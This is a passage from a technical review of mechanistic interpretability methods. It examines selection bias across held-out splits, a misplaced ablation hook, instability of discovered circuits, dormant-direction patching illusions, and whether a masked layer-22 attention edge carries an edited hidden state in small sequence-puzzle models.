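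Four of the ten splits are above the 70% line that separates a strong result from a partial one, so testing the route on a single split could have given either verdict. Split 7, for example, gives "strong" and split 8 gives "partial". The published 95% interval for the ten-split average runs from 66.9% to 70.4%, and the eight held-out splits alone give about 66% to 71%. "Partial" is the right label under the rule, but the data are also compatible with a true reduction of just over 70%.

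The cumulative masking results for D8 are more exposed to selection bias than this average, because they come from split 0, which was part of the data used to choose the edges. The layer-22 edge alone removed 24% of CUS on that split and 27% on the held-out splits, so selection had not exaggerated its effect.

The ten splits may also be less independent than they look. There are only 5,460 possible sequences of one to six moves, and training used 3,782 of them. If the test sequences have the same range of lengths, the 4,000 test items come from at most 1,678 unused sequences, so some sequences must supply more than one item. The published interval would then be somewhat too narrow.

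### New prompts and newly trained models

All ten splits use the same fine-tuned model, task and prompt wording, so they show only that the route's effect holds for other move sequences. Retraining the adapter from a different random initialization might send the edited value through other layers. A different prompt template could also matter, because it would change the distances between tokens and perhaps add tokens that could relay the value. The published interval covers none of this variation.

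Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did repeat the training. Their model is a recurrent network, not a language model. It predicts the motion of two colliding objects and keeps its state in 192 numbers. They edited that state once, to make the model continue as if one object had a different velocity, then let it run for 12 steps without further input.

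They used three trained copies of the model to develop the method. Of the ranks they tried, from 1 to 32, rank 4 was the smallest that met all their criteria in at least two copies. They then froze the rank, the strength of the edit and the pass thresholds, and trained three new copies from new random seeds. They used the frozen procedure to fit four directions separately for each new copy, because separately trained networks may store velocity differently. They were therefore testing the procedure rather than a particular set of directions.

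Liu and Chen scored trajectories with and without collisions separately:

| New copy | Edits that passed, no collision | Edits that passed, collision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

Two passes out of three was the minimum they had set in advance. That is weak evidence about how often the procedure works, because it is compatible with a very wide range of true success rates. Still, the third copy shows variation that new trajectories through the first copy could not have revealed, however many were run.

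For Q8, the equivalent test would be to train several more adapters from new seeds and apply the same scan and decision rule to each. This would show whether a single edge passes every time and whether it is always in layer 22. The adapters would all share the same pretrained weights, which might favour the same layer, so repeating the localisation in Mistral would be a stricter test.

### Five heads and a misplaced hook

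Huang's study of attention heads in GPT-2 small also uses separate data for selection and measurement, and it includes an error that testing on held-out data would probably not have revealed. The model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 of these prompts, chose heads using half of them and measured those heads on the other half.

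GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the prompts correctly, which makes accuracy a poor measure for choosing heads. Removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer, so many heads could look equally unimportant if ranked by accuracy. Huang ranked all 144 heads by how much removing each one lowered the log-probability of the correct answer, the same measure that the addition problems required. This log-probability averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition, so it could fall further on both.

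Three of the top five heads were in layer 0, one was in layer 1 and one was in the last layer. Huang compared their effects on the held-out prompts with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads | Average drop in log-probability per head | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval) |
| Random five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
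| Random five, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

No random set of either kind matched the chosen heads, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. The layer-matched sets excluded the chosen heads and never used a head twice. So many of the chosen heads share a layer that a control set could otherwise have included some of them. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves also agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.974), so luck in the first half had little influence on the choice.

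The error was in the code that removed the heads. Researchers usually intervene with a hook, which is code that intercepts an activation at a fixed point in the forward pass. While auditing an existing program, Huang found that its hook zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output, after the final matrix had mixed the heads together. This deleted part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The correct hook zeroes the head's slice of the matrix's input.

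The two versions gave almost unrelated results. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between their measured effects was 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. A researcher using the faulty hook would have reported five heads without evidence that they mattered more than the others.

Measuring those heads on new prompts would probably not have exposed the mistake. Held-out data guards against luck in the sample, but the faulty hook makes the same change to the network every time, so components that appear important on one set of prompts should also appear important on another. Huang catches this kind of error by automatically checking that the hook zeroes exactly one head's slice, leaves every other input to the final matrix unchanged, and has no effect once removed.

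Specificity was the least secure of Huang's findings. The gap between the heads' effects on copying and on addition was already borderline (p = 0.078), and it weakened in the larger rerun. Huang had committed in advance to a single rerun, with 500 prompts. Selective reporting does the most harm when results are borderline like this, because someone who ran several reruns and published only the best could have reported a significant result for the same heads. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001), so the failure may be particular to GPT-2 small.

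Huang split the prompts into halves in only one way and used only zero ablation. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros might change which heads are chosen, and using more prompts would not show whether it does.

### Choosing the method is also a selection

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as an average over all possible prompts, which researchers estimate from a sample. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge often varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error in the estimated average to about 5%. But with a common gradient-based approximation, the variation between prompts was often larger than the average effect.

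A discovered circuit is less stable than its edge scores, because a tiny change in score can add or remove an edge near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit using each sample. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 20 edges with that score share about 14 of them. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index averages above 0.8 under resampling.

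Changing the search settings made a much larger difference than changing the data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits for choosing a later year. The searches differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what they substituted for a removed edge. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and they shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits were about equally faithful, since their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts.

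*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement on a much larger scale. The study was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is useful as documentation only if another competent analyst would reach a similar conclusion. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on the task of identifying who received something, using 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation, corrupted prompt, measure, threshold, wording and random seed. Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan in advance.

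Just under half the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about how many components the behaviour depends on and which layers most of them are in. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a few components, mostly in late layers. The typical pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04.

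The 73.2% exaggerates the disagreement about where the computation happens. Thresholds that allow 10 edges or 10,000 will naturally lead to different claims about size. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size, using only the part of the claim about layers:

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Analyses with the same measure | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size, claims about layers only | 27.1% |
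| Random edges, same size, claims about layers only | 38.2% |

The searches do find something, because their circuits agree more often than random ones. But analysts would still name different layers in more than a quarter of pairs of circuits of the same size. Changing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference, so repeating the analysis on new prompts would have made each of these conflicting claims look reliable.

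Mahale's grid also gives every combination equal weight, whereas real analysts tend to copy each other's settings. In addition, one of the four measures produced over half of the surviving circuits. The 27.1% therefore describes this grid, on one small model and one task, and is not an estimate of how often two working researchers would disagree.

### Can different circuits perform the same computation?

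Disagreement about circuits' edges may matter less if the different circuits do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that they often do. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every condition used the same task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt, but the tokens ranged from rare to common across conditions.

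Edges that Makou and colleagues found for one range of token frequencies also helped broadly on the other ranges, although the circuits for rare tokens were larger and each range had edges that the others lacked. The edges found in most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within one range also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

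To check whether their tests could detect real specialisation, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. Direct ablation had confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six, the tests found differences in both the edges and what the edges did. On the copying task, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, and they did not examine separate token positions.

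The result also depends on whether the evaluation keeps only the selected edges. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge from any component in a circuit, including edges the search rejected, which can make the circuit look far more complete than it is. Compared with keeping only the selected edges, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Mahale replies that the circuits in the larger comparison were not interchangeable. When Mahale compared what the circuits did rather than which edges they contained, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.) The conflicting claims therefore can't all describe one mechanism found in slightly different places.

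The two findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the tokens. Mahale changed the method, and a third of the circuits in that study had just 10 edges out of 32,491. Circuits that small may often fail at the task, and there is no reason to expect failing circuits to behave alike. Together the studies suggest that differences between circuits are most likely to be harmless when separate tests show that each circuit can do the task.

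These problems are less likely to affect the Q8 result than a typical discovered circuit, because the Q8 result does not depend on a cut-off among many similar scores. The layer-22 edge would come first with almost any threshold. A different intervention could still change the result, and the most useful one to try would be swapping in the edge's unedited content instead of masking the edge.

The choice of the D8 route is less secure, because many other sets of four edges do at least as much damage. A slightly different selection procedure might well have produced another route with a similar score. Freezing the route protects the 68.4% from selection bias, but it can't show that these four edges were the only reasonable choice. To find out, the team could repeat the selection on many resampled datasets, using both masking and swapping, and both CUS and log-probability. Being selected repeatedly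 would be much stronger evidence that an edge carries the edited value than being selected under only one combination.

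## Does the route that carries the edit also carry the ordinary computation?

The last condition of the decision rule is that the model still works normally with the route removed. In Q8, Shih and colleagues report that the model gave the correct next bit on 82% and 79% of items without the edit, so the layer-22 edge seems to matter far more for the edit than for the normal answer. But if those figures come from runs with the edge masked, the edit reaches the readout through more than this one edge.

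### Accuracy with the edge masked

The wording of the paper's first version suggests that the edge was masked during the accuracy check. The check is meant to rule out an ablation that "breaks ordinary task performance", which it can do only with the ablation in place, and the text describes the 82% and 79% as "preserved".

The accuracy without the mask has to be inferred. It is probably about 98%, because the model followed the original state that often when the team patched random directions, which should barely disturb it. On that estimate, masking the edge lowers accuracy by 16 to 19 percentage points. In D8, masking the four-edge route left an average accuracy of 88.4%, a drop of about 10 points.

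The comparison is fair only if the items match, and they appear to. The main R scores of 0.80 in Q8 and 0.91 in D8 agree with those from the first localisation split of each task (0.7975 and 0.9125). The team's filter, which keeps only items where the original and edited states lead to different next bits, removes nothing because the next bits always differ in these puzzles.

Only 46% of the Q8 traces the model wrote itself were correct up to the edited token, which is hard to reconcile with a normal accuracy of 98%. With a 2% error rate per step, at most 12% of six-step traces would contain an error. Longer test sequences or mistakes in the visible coordinate might explain the gap. If they don't, the model's normal accuracy is well below 98%, and masking the edge lowers accuracy by less than it seems to.

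The 82% may instead come from unmasked runs. In that case, accuracy might fall to chance when the edge is masked, and the edge could carry the ordinary bit as well as the edited one. Reporting accuracy on the same 400 items with and without the mask would settle this.

### The edit still acts without the edge

If the 82% does come from masked runs, the first Q8 split gives these figures for how often the next bit follows the original state:

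| | Intact model | Layer-22 edge masked |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | about 0.98 (inferred) | 0.82 |
| With the edit | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Difference made by the edit | 0.78 | 0.34 |

The two masked runs differ only in the edit, so the edit changed at least 135 of the 400 answers without using the layer-22 edge. On the second split, it changed at least 106. If the edge were the edit's only route, the masked model would give the same answers with and without the edit, and CUS would be 1 − 2 × 0.82 = −0.64 rather than the observed 0.035.

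By this measure, masking the edge removes about 57% of the edit's effect on the first split and 64% on the second, compared with the published 94% and 110%. For the D8 route, the figure is about 42% instead of 69%. The published percentages use a CUS of zero, the chance level, as the baseline. The lower percentages use the masked model's unedited run, which is a better baseline for measuring how much of the edit's influence the edge transmits. If the intact model's normal accuracy is below 98%, the edge's share is even smaller.

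So the layer-22 edge is still the most important one found in Q8, but it probably isn't the only one that matters.

### Where the true bit could come from

The true bit could reach the readout from the hidden-bit token in layers 0 to 11, below the edit. Another edge above layer 12 could also deliver it, either all the time or through self-repair. Or the edit might open a path through the layer-22 edge that ordinary runs hardly use.

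These explanations predict different results for the edited run with the edge masked:

| Explanation, taken alone | Predicted CUS |
|---|---|
| The true bit arrives from layers 0–11, and the edit acts only through layer 22 | −0.64 |
| Another edge above layer 12 carries the current value, edited or not | about 0.64 |
| The edit acts only through layer 22, which ordinary runs don't use | −0.64 |

The observed values of 0.035 and −0.050 are about halfway between, so none of these explanations works alone. A mixture would fit if the lower layers supplied the original bit, the remaining upper edges supplied the edited one, and the model followed each about half the time. However, the balance need not be so even, and in D8 the masked model still favoured the edited state (CUS 0.245). Another possibility is that contradictory inputs confuse the model.

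The mixture could also explain some of the 20% of items where the edit fails in the intact model, because the original bit from the lower layers may override the edited one. If so, masking those lower edges should raise R above 0.80.

Results on D8 hint at an early route. In the pretrained and final-answer versions, probes read the next hidden bit with about 75% accuracy as early as layers 3 and 5. Knowing only the current bit would give the same accuracy, because the next bit matches it three quarters of the time in D8. The result is trivial if the probes were reading the hidden-bit token itself, but if they were reading the readout position, the current bit had arrived there long before layer 12.

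Even if the 82% comes from masked runs, it shows only that the model can produce the ordinary answer without the edge. The model may still use the edge when nothing is masked. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem context distortion. Replacing signals in one part of a model changes the inputs to the rest, which may then compute differently.

One study compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four search methods, using a standard score for how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 such errors, though the researchers had chosen those 100 errors because they were persistent. Masking a single edge disturbs a model much less than replacing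 everything outside a small circuit, but the same caution applies.

### How an edit can use a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can produce exactly the right output through a path that the model never uses in ordinary runs. In their simplest example, a network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always x.

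Nothing reads the first hidden number, so it is causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would change the output if it moved. The third does all the work. Now take a run with x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x = 5:

| | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Run with x = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Run with x = 5 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First run, patched along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
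| First run, with the first two numbers replaced separately | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the output changes to 5 although the third hidden number is still 1. The two runs differ by 4 in the first number, which nothing uses. A patch along the diagonal has to split that difference equally, adding 2 to the first number and 2 to the second. The second number normally doesn't change, but the output counts it double, so the patch raises the output by 4.

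Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who received something. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token. The aim was to make the model name the wrong person. The scores below show how much of the preference for the right name each patch removed, so more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average:

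| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part ignored downstream | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction removes nearly half of the preference, yet replacing the layer's whole activation slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part that the layer's output matrix discards. That matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. (For the residual stream, the team counted a part as ignored if three attention heads known to read this information could not see it.)

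These scores come from new names, objects and sentence templates, so using separate test data doesn't prevent the problem. The team also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the direction's success can't depend on anything that layer had learned. Patching 100 dimensions instead of one produced the same pattern.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as ordinary facts about information spread over many neurons. Natural activations vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so a genuine direction may well include a part that has no effect on them.

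They support this with the toy network's third hidden number, which everyone agrees is genuine. They remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output. Patching with what is left gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

However, this result depends on scaling. The remaining direction has length less than one, and patching along it requires rescaling it to length one, which brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because the toy network's output depends on only one line through its hidden space. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from false ones.

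Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference halfway is significant even if it rarely flips the answer. That seems right, and the contrast with the whole-layer patch needs explaining whether or not the answer flips. Wu and colleagues also object that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

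The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a component. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction look genuine. They call the MLP direction illusory because they treat MLPs and the residual stream as separate parts with different functions. They also think it unlikely that every unused MLP contains strong signals that happen to cancel. Neither side offers an independent definition of the true mechanism. For localisation, either view implies that a successful patch shows only that a network can use a value in a certain way, and that other evidence is needed to show that it normally does.

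### Does the Q8 edit create a natural state?

The Q8 edit acts on the residual stream, where both teams got good results. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain why this is safer. Everything computed earlier at a position passes through its residual stream, so no earlier component can get round the patch. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both this version and the reply.)

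That argument is weaker for Q8. The GPT-2 patch was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The Q8 edit is at an earlier token, and information from that token may already have reached the readout in any of the 12 layers below the edit.

The way Shih and colleagues built the edit provides better evidence. They compared average activations for hidden bits 0 and 1 at the same visible coordinate, instead of searching for any direction that changed the output, so the edit follows a difference that occurs in ordinary runs. It also reached full strength with one direction and still worked with 16 and with the whole vector. In the toy network, by contrast, the false direction's effect disappears when the patch can set the first two numbers separately.

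Patching everything outside the chosen subspace had almost no effect in Q8, but this control doesn't help here because the toy network's false direction also passes it. Patching everything outside that direction gives the hidden numbers (3, −2, 5) and leaves the output unchanged at 1.

Perhaps the best evidence comes from the conflicting-continuation control, where a single activation that the model produced in a real occurrence of the other state worked as well as the constructed edit. The edited vector is therefore probably close to one that the model produces naturally.

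Even when the edit comes from a real activation, the edited run combines activations that never occur together in an ordinary run. The hidden-bit token encodes the original bit up to layer 11 and the edited bit from layer 12, whereas it normally encodes the same bit at every layer. The readout therefore receives conflicting information, and the model may use its edges differently as a result.

### Edits in traces the model writes

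The table gives the share of runs that followed the edited state when the model had written the trace itself, correctly up to the edited token:

| | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next hidden bit | 0.660 | 0.902 |
| Second bit after the edit | 0.733 | 0.861 |
| Third bit | 0.702 | 0.862 |
| Fourth bit | 0.701 | 0.851 |
| Final answer | 0.723 | 0.845 |

The first row is stronger evidence than the later ones. Once the model has written a changed bit, it can compute every later state from its own text, so a change that persists in those rows doesn't show that the internal edit is still active.

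D8 does about as well on generated traces as on supplied ones, but Q8 falls from 0.80 to 0.66. The drop probably comes from a difference in the items, either because this test keeps only sequences that the model gets right or because it may place the edit at a different step. It can't be due to who wrote the text, because a correct generated trace contains exactly the same tokens as a supplied one, so the model computes essentially the same vectors from both.

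One possible reason is that the model has several good sources for the true bit on these sequences, which lead it to the right answer but also counteract the edit. One test would be to check whether the edit fails more often on sequences where the unedited model is most confident. Masking the layer-22 edge on these sequences would also help.

### Swapping the edge between ordinary runs

A researcher could test whether the edge carries the ordinary hidden bit by using two traces with no edit. Starting from 00|0, the moves T, Q lead to 11|1 and the moves Q, T lead to 11|0. If the next move is W in both cases, the correct next bits are 0 and 1, respectively. The two traces have the same length, so their tokens line up.

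In the first run, the researcher would replace the key and value that the readout gets from the hidden-bit token in layer 22 with those from the second run. If the predicted bit changes from 0 to 1, the edge carries the ordinary hidden bit. A good control is a run with the moves W, T, W, which also passes through 11|1. Swapping in its key and value should not change the predicted bit, because the hidden bit is the same and only the history differs.

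If the prediction doesn't change, other edges may still be supplying the true bit. The next step would be to swap the connection in all 28 layers at once, then only in layers 0 to 11, then only in layers 12 to 27. If the full swap doesn't change the prediction either, the model may be computing the bit from earlier states and moves. If swapping only the lower layers changes many answers, the true bit reaches the readout before layer 12.

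Masking the lower-layer edges together with the layer-22 edge would test the same idea. If the original bit comes through the lower-layer edges, accuracy without the edit should fall from 82% towards 50%. In the edited run, CUS should rise above zero because the original bit no longer competes with the edited one. If accuracy stays near 82%, the model must be getting the bit through another edge above layer 12 or computing it from the rest of the trace.

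Masking an edge in 13 layers moves much more attention than masking it in one, so the researcher should also mask the visible-coordinate edges in the same 13 layers. As a further check, the researcher could mask the hidden-bit edge in all 16 layers from layer 12 upwards. The edited and unedited runs should then give exactly the same prediction, unless a token in between relays the edit.
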